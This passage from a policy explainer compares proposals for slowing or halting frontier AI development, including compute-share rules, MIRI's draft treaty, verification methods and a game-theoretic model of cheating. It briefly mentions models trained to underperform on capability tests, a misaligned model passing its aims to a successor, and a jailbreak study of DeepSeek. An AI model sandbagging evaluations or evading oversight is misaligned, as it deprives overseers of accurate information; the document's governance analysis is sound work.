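The arithmetic mostly supports this. In the runaway example with a 75-day wait, the first generation takes longer than today's 120 days, but the fourth and fifth take less. Once generations reached the 75-day minimum, they would arrive 1.6 times as often as now, and each could be a bigger improvement than the last. With a 14-day wait, they could eventually arrive more than eight times as often. So a fixed wait can prevent an explosion, but progress can still accelerate. To prevent acceleration, an agency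 would have to lengthen the wait as models improved, or block models whose safeguards had fallen behind. Amodei's outline would allow both, so Yoon's "nothing" is too strong. However, the outline only requires the agency to have these powers, not to use them in time.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects to the 14 days in particular. He assumes that Anthropic is six generations from losing control of its models, which he thinks may be a gross overestimate, and that no progress happens during the waits. On those assumptions, the public gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would give 360 to 540 days. Häggström says Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same, which he considers indefensible for a company that might destroy the world.

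Amodei doesn't go further for the same reasons he gives against a pause: rivalry with authoritarian states, AI's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief. Amodei also believes that other companies copy Anthropic's good practices because they compete for the same recruits and customers, and that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is ahead. On that view, if Anthropic lost its lead by waiting a long time, it would also lose some of its ability to change the industry. He acknowledges a tension, because staying ahead also speeds up the field.

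This better explains why Anthropic would begin with a 14-day wait when acting alone than why a law should begin with 60 to 90 days. A law would bind every American developer, so Anthropic wouldn't lose ground to OpenAI no matter how long the wait was. The case for a short legal wait depends on foreign rivals and the value of getting AI's benefits sooner.

### Using only older models for research

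The AI Futures Project would let companies use an AI model for research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This amounts to a much longer waiting period, with no exception for small improvements.

Anthropic says that the length of task models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. If that continued and new models arrived steadily, the newest model allowed for research would handle tasks this long compared with the newest model in existence:

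| Minimum age of the model | Length of task it can handle |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% |
| 60 days | 71% |
| 90 days | 60% |
| 6 months | 35% |
| 9 months | 21% |

A nine-month rule would therefore change the work far more than Anthropic's wait does, but researchers would still have AI to work with. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, so the rule would let them use it by December, and they would get whatever part of the fourfold gain they reported in March was real. They could also run many more copies of it, since the rule restricts only a model's age.

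AI Futures Project projects that the rule would slow progress only a little at first and more later. It expects progress under the rule to be faster than under its limits on compute when capabilities are low, and slower when they are high. The rule has more effect the faster AI improves itself, because nine months matters more when models change more in that time. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose the rule, since on their view it would slow progress only a little.

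The project sees two further advantages. The rule would give a misaligned model less chance to pass its aims on to a successor. It would also probably give the public access to a model before its developer could use it for AI research, so outsiders would have time to find its flaws.

Enforcement depends on auditors who can see what each model is doing inside the company. The project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Without them, safety researchers would also have to use old models, which would waste some of the time gained. A company could also train an old model further on a new model's answers, giving the old model newer abilities without changing its official date. The law would have to reset a model's age after further training, at least when the training made the model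 noticeably more capable.

### Limits on research compute

The project's alternative is to leave companies with less compute for research. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers, and put at least 25% towards safety research that it published or outside safety nonprofits. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including training runs, experiments and any AI systems doing the research.

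For a company with a million chips, that 5% would be 50,000. William Fithian estimated GPT-6 Astra's training run at four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, so the same run would take at least eight to twelve months on 50,000 and leave no chips for experiments. The company would still earn money from most of its chips, which makes the rule easier to accept than a ban on training.

Auditors would check that compute reported as serving customers was actually used for that. This is mostly bookkeeping, and AI Futures Project thinks it might be enough when combined with harsh penalties, staff interviews and whistleblower protection. The obvious way for a developer to cheat is to get customers to do the research. An outside firm could pay to run a model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back, or the developer could train on its own records of customers' conversations. AI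 Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data.

Auditing the safety share is harder because safety and capabilities research overlap so much. The project would therefore make companies publish their code and results. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors could approve exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's design. But companies may keep their best methods out of experiments whose details will become public, and the findings may then apply less well to their real models. The project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it to 25% only if the research proved useful.

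The project assumes that safety work will produce some capability gains anyway, so it models the rule as though companies could use 10% of their compute for capabilities. It projects a slowdown from Automated Coder onwards, mostly at the lower levels of capability. A fixed percentage also restricts companies less as they buy more chips. If a company's total compute doubled every year, its 5% share would be as large after two years as 20% is today. The government would have to measure capabilities regularly and reduce the shares, and a company might train its models to do badly on the tests. The project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models on AI research tasks and seeing whether their scores jumped.

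Raising the customers' share to 100% would turn the rule into a pause on frontier training, though staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and companies could stockpile training data beforehand. The project would accept such a pause as a stopgap, then choose either the compute shares or the age rule, and eventually move to the limit on each company's risk.

### The time gained in total

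The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could buy "at most a year or so" with any rule it chose if China didn't slow down too. That is about how long it expects China would need to catch up if the United States halted. A stricter American rule would use up that year faster without making it longer. Eli Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* give a smaller gain of about half a year, with takeoff lasting about 1.5 years under domestic regulation and one year in a race.

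The choice of rule therefore mostly affects when the extra time comes. Compute shares delay the start of the dangerous period, while the age rule and a long waiting period do more to lengthen the period itself, when extra time is most valuable. The age rule is better suited to this than a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but it would require inspectors to recognise AI research, whereas compute shares would mainly require them to count compute.

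Even a well-timed delay of one year may be too short. In the earlier toy calculation, dangerous systems arrived in three years, but a workforce ten times the present size needed 4.6 years to finish the alignment research. An extra year would leave that workforce about seven months short. The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could buy years and potentially decades.

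## How would an international halt work, and could it be verified?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States stopped building more capable frontier models, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrain the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A long halt therefore requires both countries to stop and some way of restraining everyone else.

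Researchers have published three fairly detailed designs for an international halt. A proposal by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban large training runs and some AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would let capabilities rise to an agreed level and then pause them. In October 2026, a group of academics proposed a "hardwired pause", which would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models.

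### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft sets its limits in FLOP because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Miotti and Wasil proposed the same cap. Several companies had already passed it by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for instance, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

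Under the draft, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, while smaller runs would not. The developer would have to show inspectors its code and training data, estimate how much compute it would use, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the data centre. The draft keeps something like step-by-step approval for medium-sized models and bans the largest ones outright.

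People could keep using existing models. Developers could train them further, but only with up to 10²³ FLOP, since a strong model may become much more capable with relatively little extra training.

To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Any cluster of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them if necessary and register them with the agreement's technical body. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely after a move.

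Limits on compute would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. The draft would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training spread across many sites, and on faster AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

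The United States and China would initially run the agreement through an executive council where each had a veto. Other countries would have a reason to join, since members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. If a country refused to join and worked towards superintelligence, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, but could escalate to disrupting the project. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades.

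### Plan A

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper on international AI deals, summarises *Plan A*'s timetable. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI improve under supervision until it reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, then pause for five years and restart in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters. If the deal fails, the plan calls for destroying new compute. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

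*Plan A* treats research very differently from MIRI's draft. The two governments would slow the development of better algorithms, but developers would have to publish their ideas. Outsiders could then judge the risks, and each country would have less reason to worry that the other was hiding an important discovery.

One reader of the project's announcement objected that open research could lead someone to publish an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The reader would let only researchers with security clearances share advanced methods, and would keep Chinese officials constantly present in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. A member of the project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments learned of such an algorithm in secret,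 each could use it without the other knowing.

Secrecy would probably protect better against small groups, while publication makes it easier for the two governments to trust each other. If a dangerous algorithm exists and is easy to find, neither would keep the world safe for long.

The project also outlines a longer ban, "Plan S". The same member called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A."

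### The hardwired pause

More than two dozen researchers proposed the hardwired pause in a working paper. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (an economist, a statistician and a philosopher at Berkeley), described it in the newspaper article *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint also carried in English. Under the proposal, chipmakers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make "inference-only" chips. These would run existing models quickly but restrict operations that training requires, making them impractical for training new models.

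In one version, the manufacturer builds an approved model's design and weights into the chip's circuits. Such chips already exist, but few companies want a chip tied to a model that will soon be outdated. If companies stopped training new frontier models, these chips would remain useful for much longer.

The chips already in data centres are harder to deal with. Governments would have to find and register nearly all of them and check what their owners used them for. As inference-only chips became available, owners would phase out the old chips. Scientists might still use some of the old ones for declared research in internationally supervised "scientific preserves".

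Holliday told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years. The working paper covers only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can check that the other has paused. Holliday thinks the United States could also pause alone for a while, which might make China interested in joining.

Inference-only chips would preserve most of the economic benefits of today's AI, which makes this design easier to accept than switching data centres off. But they could run AI agents that look for better training methods. The agents would have few chips on which to test their ideas, so research would be much slower than it is today, but it might not stop.

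The three designs compare as follows:

| | MIRI's draft | *Plan A* | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and some AI research | Progress beyond agreed levels, and unaudited training | Making chips that can train frontier models |
| What continues | Existing models, smaller training runs and AI for particular uses | Supervised progress until 2035, then existing models and safety research | Approved models and supervised scientific research |
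| How long it lasts | Until it is safe to proceed, perhaps decades | 2029 to 2040, with a full pause for the last five years | About ten years |

MIRI's draft would take effect fastest because its ban on large training runs doesn't depend on replacing chips. It would also forbid the most, including runs smaller than many that companies have already completed. *Plan A* would give alignment researchers much better models to work with, but people would have to control those models safely for years.

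None of these designs has the political support it needs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures that could lead to the full agreement they propose. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part, but that it could change quickly if AI-enabled cyberattacks crippled critical infrastructure.

### What could someone do with 16 chips?

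MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. The time such a cluster would need to reach one of the draft's limits is

time = FLOP limit / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a real training run achieves. Scher and colleagues assume 50%, which they consider realistic but optimistic. They also assume a low-precision number format, FP8, in which an H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The cluster therefore does

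16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

and would reach the 10²⁴ limit in

10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or two years, as the paper says. Few people would break the law for two years to train a model weaker than ones they can already download.

But Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. After two years at that rate, the cluster could use a ninth of the compute to match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. The last column assumes that the same improvement applies to every kind of training.

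| Rule in MIRI's draft | Limit | Time on 16 H100s now | Time for the same result after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above this needs permission | 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 0.8 days |
| Ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 8 days |
| Ban on training new models | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 81 days |

Scher and colleagues accept that people could use undeclared chips to train a model past the lowest limit, but they think models of that size pose little danger with current algorithms. The limit on further training looks like a bigger weakness. Even without better algorithms, somebody could download a powerful model and train it past that limit in about ten weeks, on a cluster they don't have to declare.

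The technical body could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored chips. To keep the original two years, it would have to allow fewer than two H100s after two years of progress, and less than one after three. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try. A single invention can also bring sudden progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress.

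The draft restricts research, and it singles out methods for training across many sites because ten groups with 16 chips each could pass the 10²⁴ limit in 73 days if they could combine their chips efficiently.

### Could a hardwired pause last ten years?

Better algorithms would also weaken the hardwired pause, although the amount of compute involved starts out much larger. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra's training run used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, or about 500,000 chip-months (a chip-month is one chip running for a month). The table shows how much compute an equally capable model would need later, at the historical rate of algorithmic progress and at a slower rate.

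| Years into the pause | Compute needed falls threefold each year | Compute needed falls 1.5-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 chip-months | 500,000 chip-months |
| 2 | 56,000 | 222,000 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 66,000 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 8,700 |

If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, after ten years someone could match Astra with nine chips in a month, and no inspector could prevent that. At the slower rate, they would need 1,000 chips for almost nine months, which inspectors would have some chance of noticing. Matching Astra would not by itself advance the frontier, but better algorithms would also reduce the compute needed for more capable models.

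A pause would slow algorithmic progress, because researchers test new methods by training models. One commenter on *Plan A* thinks that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. But nobody knows how much a pause would slow progress, or whether a trend measured over a few years would last for ten. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the length of their pause depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. On these figures, a ten-year pause is plausible only if progress slows well below its historical rate.

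### Finding the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done. Verifying a halt begins with locating the AI chips.

New chips are the easier part because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that:

- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.
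- TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory.

Inspectors at these companies' factories could record each chip and follow it to a declared data centre. If a factory refused inspection, the other countries could cut off its supplies. Building a secret replacement for this industry would be very hard. Shipping one of ASML's machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML relies on mirrors from a single German company. China has come closest to making everything at home but still needs some foreign components, according to Fithian.

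Existing chips are harder to locate. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find because of their size and electricity use, and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy to find too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The limit in their draft therefore falls in a range where they expect enforcement to be hard.

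How much this matters depends on what the halt is meant to prevent. Under the same assumptions, 1,000 hidden H100s could pass MIRI's 10²⁴ limit in 12 days, but they would need more than 40 years to repeat Astra's training run with today's methods. A small secret cluster could therefore exceed the limit quickly without coming close to training a frontier model, at least until algorithms improved.

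Fithian also points out that chips leave long paper trails, since companies record their purchases and deduct the cost from their taxes. These records would help a government find chips that companies own, but would do much less to reveal chips that a government was hiding from its treaty partners. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could deliberately undermine the search on its own territory. Their draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and "challenge inspections", in which other countries demand access to a suspicious site.

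Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government data centres probably didn't exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understood how much military power AI could provide. If so, each year of delay makes a halt harder to verify. Eichengreen and colleagues also warn in Mint that countries might not stick to a pause without a complete enough count of existing chips.

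### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors then need to make sure that declared chips are not secretly training new models. MIRI's draft would combine several methods, because each could miss something:

- Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras stay at the data centre.
- Sensors measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic.
- The operator declares what the chips are doing, and inspectors rerun some of the work to see whether the results match.
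- Special cables limit how fast the chips can exchange data. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections than inference does, so slow cables would allow a company to serve customers but prevent it from training a large model.

Nuclear inspectors already do similar work on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. But AI inspectors have to recognise a computation rather than the physical material that nuclear inspectors look for. Two computations can look similar from outside, and a developer may change its methods to disguise one as the other.

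Chips that report their own activity could eventually replace many of the inspectors, but a halt that began now would need people on site. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers would need two to five years to develop a version that could withstand a competent government secretly trying to cheat. They knew of no significant progress since then, but thought that once the devices were ready, engineers might be able to add them to existing chips in one to two years.

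If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments might have to shut chips down even if nobody had cheated, because they might not trust the monitoring. The world would then lose today's AI services as well as future models, and support for the halt would probably fall quickly.

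Military and intelligence agencies are another difficulty, because they are unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. MIRI's draft would let sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and admit inspectors less often. Governments probably would not sign without some exception of this kind, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of these sites.

The most serious change since MIRI wrote its draft is that running existing models (inference) now seems to contribute to AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence just by running, so they focused on training, which is easier to recognise. That assumption now looks doubtful, because METR estimates that AI has helped Anthropic's models improve almost twice as fast.

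Scher and colleagues warned that if AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise lists restricting inference to prevent uncontrolled AI research as an ability authorities may need. Inspectors would have to know what AI agents were working on, which they could not determine from the chips alone.

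### Monitoring researchers

Scher and colleagues think restricting research is normally a bad idea but necessary here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Governments would interview those people, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers.

Inspectors would also get some indirect evidence from medium-sized training runs. If a developer used a technique that wasn't on the approved list, someone had probably done forbidden research. But a secret group would have no reason to reveal its methods this way. Researchers don't need a factory to think about an algorithm, and they could test early ideas on a few unmonitored chips.

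AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a more thorough form of inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad access to the offices of frontier AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but couldn't change anything. This would let them check detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research autonomously. It addresses the problem of inference better than sensors in a data centre. But it would also expose companies' secrets to inspectors from a rival country, and it works only at companies the inspectors know about.

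The few thousand experts MIRI counts may be few enough to monitor, but a small group could use AI agents to do work that once needed many skilled people. Interviews can't cover the agents, so inspectors would depend on records of what the agents did.

Restricting research would also raise legal problems. Scher and colleagues compare such restrictions to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in the private sector. They note that American courts have never settled whether this secrecy rule is constitutional. Publishing an algorithm is closer to ordinary speech than running 100,000 chips is, so MIRI's research ban would probably be harder to defend under the First Amendment than its limits on training.

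Monitoring AI research is the least developed part of a halt, and a long halt depends on it heavily. In the short term, governments can detect large training runs without knowing every researcher's work, because the runs are conspicuous. But the longer the halt lasts, the more an undetected improvement in algorithms could matter.

### How long would two rivals keep to a pause?

Even with good inspections, a country might cheat if it expected to get far ahead before its rival could respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this in a November 2026 working paper.

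Gan assumes one country leads the other by six months. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader, and has less left to learn from it as the gap closes.

In the main example, both countries agree to a 36-month pause. They stop improving their models, but their total compute keeps doubling every six months, so a country that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with. The time the follower would need to catch up by cheating falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme, even though the gap between their models has not changed.

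Each country compares what it would gain from different outcomes. Gan values an outcome at 2.5 for a country if both keep to the deal, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. If monitors catch a cheat in time, the race resumes. Suppose monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and *w* is the number of months before the cheat succeeds. Cheating is unattractive only if

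*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*

Better monitoring costs more. In the model each country pays 27 × *m*, and it won't pay more than it gains from having the deal, so

*m* ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) / 27 ≈ 0.056

Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating would then cost more than the deal is worth to either country.

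The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
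| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |

With cheaper monitoring, the 31.8-month figure is just the end of the period the model covers. After that, the pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

Gan says these numbers are illustrations and that some of the game's values are not based on evidence. The numbers also depend on how dangerous both governments think a race would be. With the AI Futures Project's much higher example of a 75% risk at full speed, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than resume the race. The follower would know this and could cheat without fear of a response. Safety research during the pause makes a restart less dangerous, and in this version cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

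Gan's model also covers only whether cheating would be worthwhile. With the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. People who think one secret project could end in human extinction would want far more monitoring, and the countries in the model might refuse to pay for it.

The specific numbers of months deserve little weight, but it is plausible that cheating gets easier if training compute keeps growing during a pause, and this matters for the design of a halt. MIRI's draft would let the executive council cap annual chip production, and the hardwired pause would prevent the addition of chips that can train frontier models. In Gan's model, either measure would give countries longer to respond. *Plan A* is more vulnerable to cheating because it relies on growing compute and its full pause lasts 60 months, longer than any period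 in the table.

### Ending a halt

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, though they leave the details open:

- Alignment researchers have solved such problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and stop dangerous AI from spreading.
- An internationally monitored project is in place to develop AI cautiously.

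World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Each might be reasonable, but together they could keep the halt going long after the alignment problem was solved.

Under MIRI's draft, both the United States and China would have to agree to relax the limits, so the halt would continue if either refused. This makes a reckless restart less likely. It also gives each country a veto that it could use for reasons unrelated to safety, such as winning a trade concession or delaying a restart until its own developers were in a better position.

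Like an approval authority, governments would also have to judge models that nobody has built yet, and years of success with existing models would not be enough evidence. A cautious government would therefore raise the limits in small steps and test its predictions each time, much as *Plan A* does before 2035. Limits on chip production during the halt would also reduce the compute overhang that could otherwise cause a sudden jump in capability.

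Governments can enforce a pause through controls on chips only until better algorithms let people train frontier models on a few hidden chips. That could happen before alignment researchers have finished their work. An agreement that also restricted research on such algorithms might last longer, but only if the restrictions worked.

A halt could also end because one country believed the other was cheating. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might then have to choose whether to keep the agreement while a secret project builds superintelligence, or abandon it and build superintelligence themselves.

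## Could a slowdown or a halt make matters worse?

A halt that collapsed into a race against a secret project could leave people in more danger than no halt at all. Critics think slowing AI could also backfire in several other ways, some of which don't depend on anyone cheating.

### Would China catch up?

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, calls rules that slow Western developers more than others "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution." Amodei rejects a stop partly because he shares some of this worry, but he believes companies could slow down together without the US losing its lead.

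Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the lead over China matters because, if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. Chinese developers also seem to be less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the CAISI finding comes from the US government.

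Estimates of the lead are fairly close to one another:

| Source | American lead | Time for China to catch up if only the US stopped |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 4–8 months | About a year |
| Anthropic, 2026 | At least several months | No estimate |
| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | No estimate | About six months |

The AI Futures Project expects Chinese companies to take longer to catch up than the length of the American lead, because they copy so much from American companies. If American companies stopped improving their models, there would soon be nothing new to copy. The main method of copying is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers.

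A simple calculation shows how this limits a slowdown by the United States alone. Suppose American companies lead Chinese companies by six months, both now progress at the same speed, and Chinese companies would progress half as fast without new American work to copy. Suppose also that Chinese progress slows in proportion to the American slowdown.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Time until the lead is gone | American progress given up by then |
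|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 12 months | 12 months' worth |
| 50% | 75% | 24 months | 12 months' worth |
| 80% | 90% | 60 months | 12 months' worth |

The delay is the same in every row because it equals the lead divided by China's speed without copying, or 6 / 0.5 = 12 months. This fits the AI Futures Project's view that no American rule could gain much more than a year. Anthropic thinks the United States could establish a lead of 12–24 months by stopping distillation and closing gaps in its chip controls. On the same assumptions, an 18-month lead would allow a three-year delay. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Strict export controls could therefore make an American slowdown safer, though many people see the two policies as opposites.

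The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most, because China could otherwise steal superhuman AI right after American companies built it.

The objection that a slowdown would help China win the AI race has little force against modest rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. It adds that most supporters of a full pause want China to join. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, doubts that China would, and thinks its interest in safeguards is largely a way to reduce the American advantage. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, wanted American negotiators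 to find out by discussing the speed of AI development in their September talks with China.

A pause would be riskier if progress is about to accelerate sharply. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that under steady progress, a lab that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. But if progress accelerates sharply, the first lab to start full recursive self-improvement could end up many years ahead in effect. A country that paused just before that point and let a rival reach it first would fall behind by far more than a few months.

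How fast China could progress without copying is the most important figure and the least certain. American companies could learn a lot about it by shutting out the fraudulent accounts, then comparing Chinese and American models on tests that neither side had seen. If the Chinese models kept pace, an American pause would provide only about as much time as the American lead.

### Would unused chips cause a sudden jump?

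Factories can keep making chips during a pause on training. When the pause ends, companies can use all the accumulated chips, together with any better methods researchers have found. This is called a compute overhang. Astral Codex Ten explains that it could be dangerous because people can find and fix problems while AI improves gradually, but may be unable to cope with one model far more powerful than anything before it.

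Goldstein reports that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022. The example below assumes slower growth, with capacity tripling every year. It also assumes that the largest training run grows at the same rate unless a rule prevents it. The pause lasts two years, and the size of each training run is given as a multiple of the first.

| Policy | Start | Just before the pause ends | Just after | A year later |
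|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Pause on training only | 1 | 1 | 9 | 27 |
| Pause on training and on adding chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Pause on training, then a rule that runs may only triple each year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

After a two-year pause on training only, developers can go straight to training runs nine times as large as those before the pause. If researchers also made training three times as efficient each year, as they have in the past, the effective increase would be 81-fold. The jump wouldn't be instant, since a frontier run takes months and customers would still be using many of the chips.

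Even then, nobody has more compute than they would have had without a pause. The overhang means people lose the intermediate models they might have learned from, but they still gain the two years. Whether the pause was worthwhile depends on how much alignment research people did in that time and how badly they needed those intermediate models.

The size of the jump depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. At this growth rate, capacity would increase 1.7-fold in six months and 243-fold in five years. Overhang was therefore a fairly weak objection to the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, but it is a strong one to a long halt that lets companies keep adding chips.

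The last two policies in the table produce the same training runs but are not equally safe. Under the rule on growth, companies have 27 times the original capacity a year after the pause but may use only 3 times. If the agreement collapsed then, training runs could jump ninefold. The AI Futures Project calls such unused capacity "dry tinder", and *Plan A* provides for destroying compute because of this risk. A cap on chips avoids the problem, but people lose whatever useful work the extra chips would have done. The project worries less about overhang under domestic rules, which it doesn't expect to last as long.

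Developers could test how dangerous a jump in compute would be by training a series of small models, predicting what a model with nine times the compute will do, then training that model under tight security and checking the prediction. If such predictions kept failing, governments would have a strong reason to cap chips as well as training.

### Would the work move somewhere worse?

Koonin argues that governments can supervise banks because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. But an AI company that found its supervisor intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its models. Researchers everywhere can read about the main methods, and Koonin thinks a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account." Authoritarian states could also treat an international agreement as optional, even though democracies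 would obey it.

In 2023, Nora Belrose predicted that a pause would lead illegal labs to train models remotely on computers in countries without one. She also expected the least safety-conscious researchers to join foreign labs, perhaps without leaving home, and other governments to invest heavily to get ahead while they could. Astral Codex Ten reproduces her predictions.

A pause that ignored data centres abroad would be easy to evade. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. They can do so because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Federal prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

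But the credit card Koonin describes wouldn't pay for the 100,000 or more chips that a frontier model probably needs, and whoever rented them out would know about it. Koonin is right about smaller models, and his point will apply to more models as training becomes cheaper. For now, a government could prevent much of the evasion by applying its rules to remote training and to any company that rents out that many chips.

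Koonin's doubts about treaties are harder to answer. He compares AI with greenhouse gases, where governments signed ambitious agreements and then missed or revised their targets. He expects compliance to be worse with AI because a country that cheats gains military power as well as money. In the 2023 debate, David Manheim pointed to successful bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and argued that imperfect treaties often do some good. But manufacturers could replace those chemicals, and a government that gives up a more capable model may have no substitute. After the debate, Manheim was convinced that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued.

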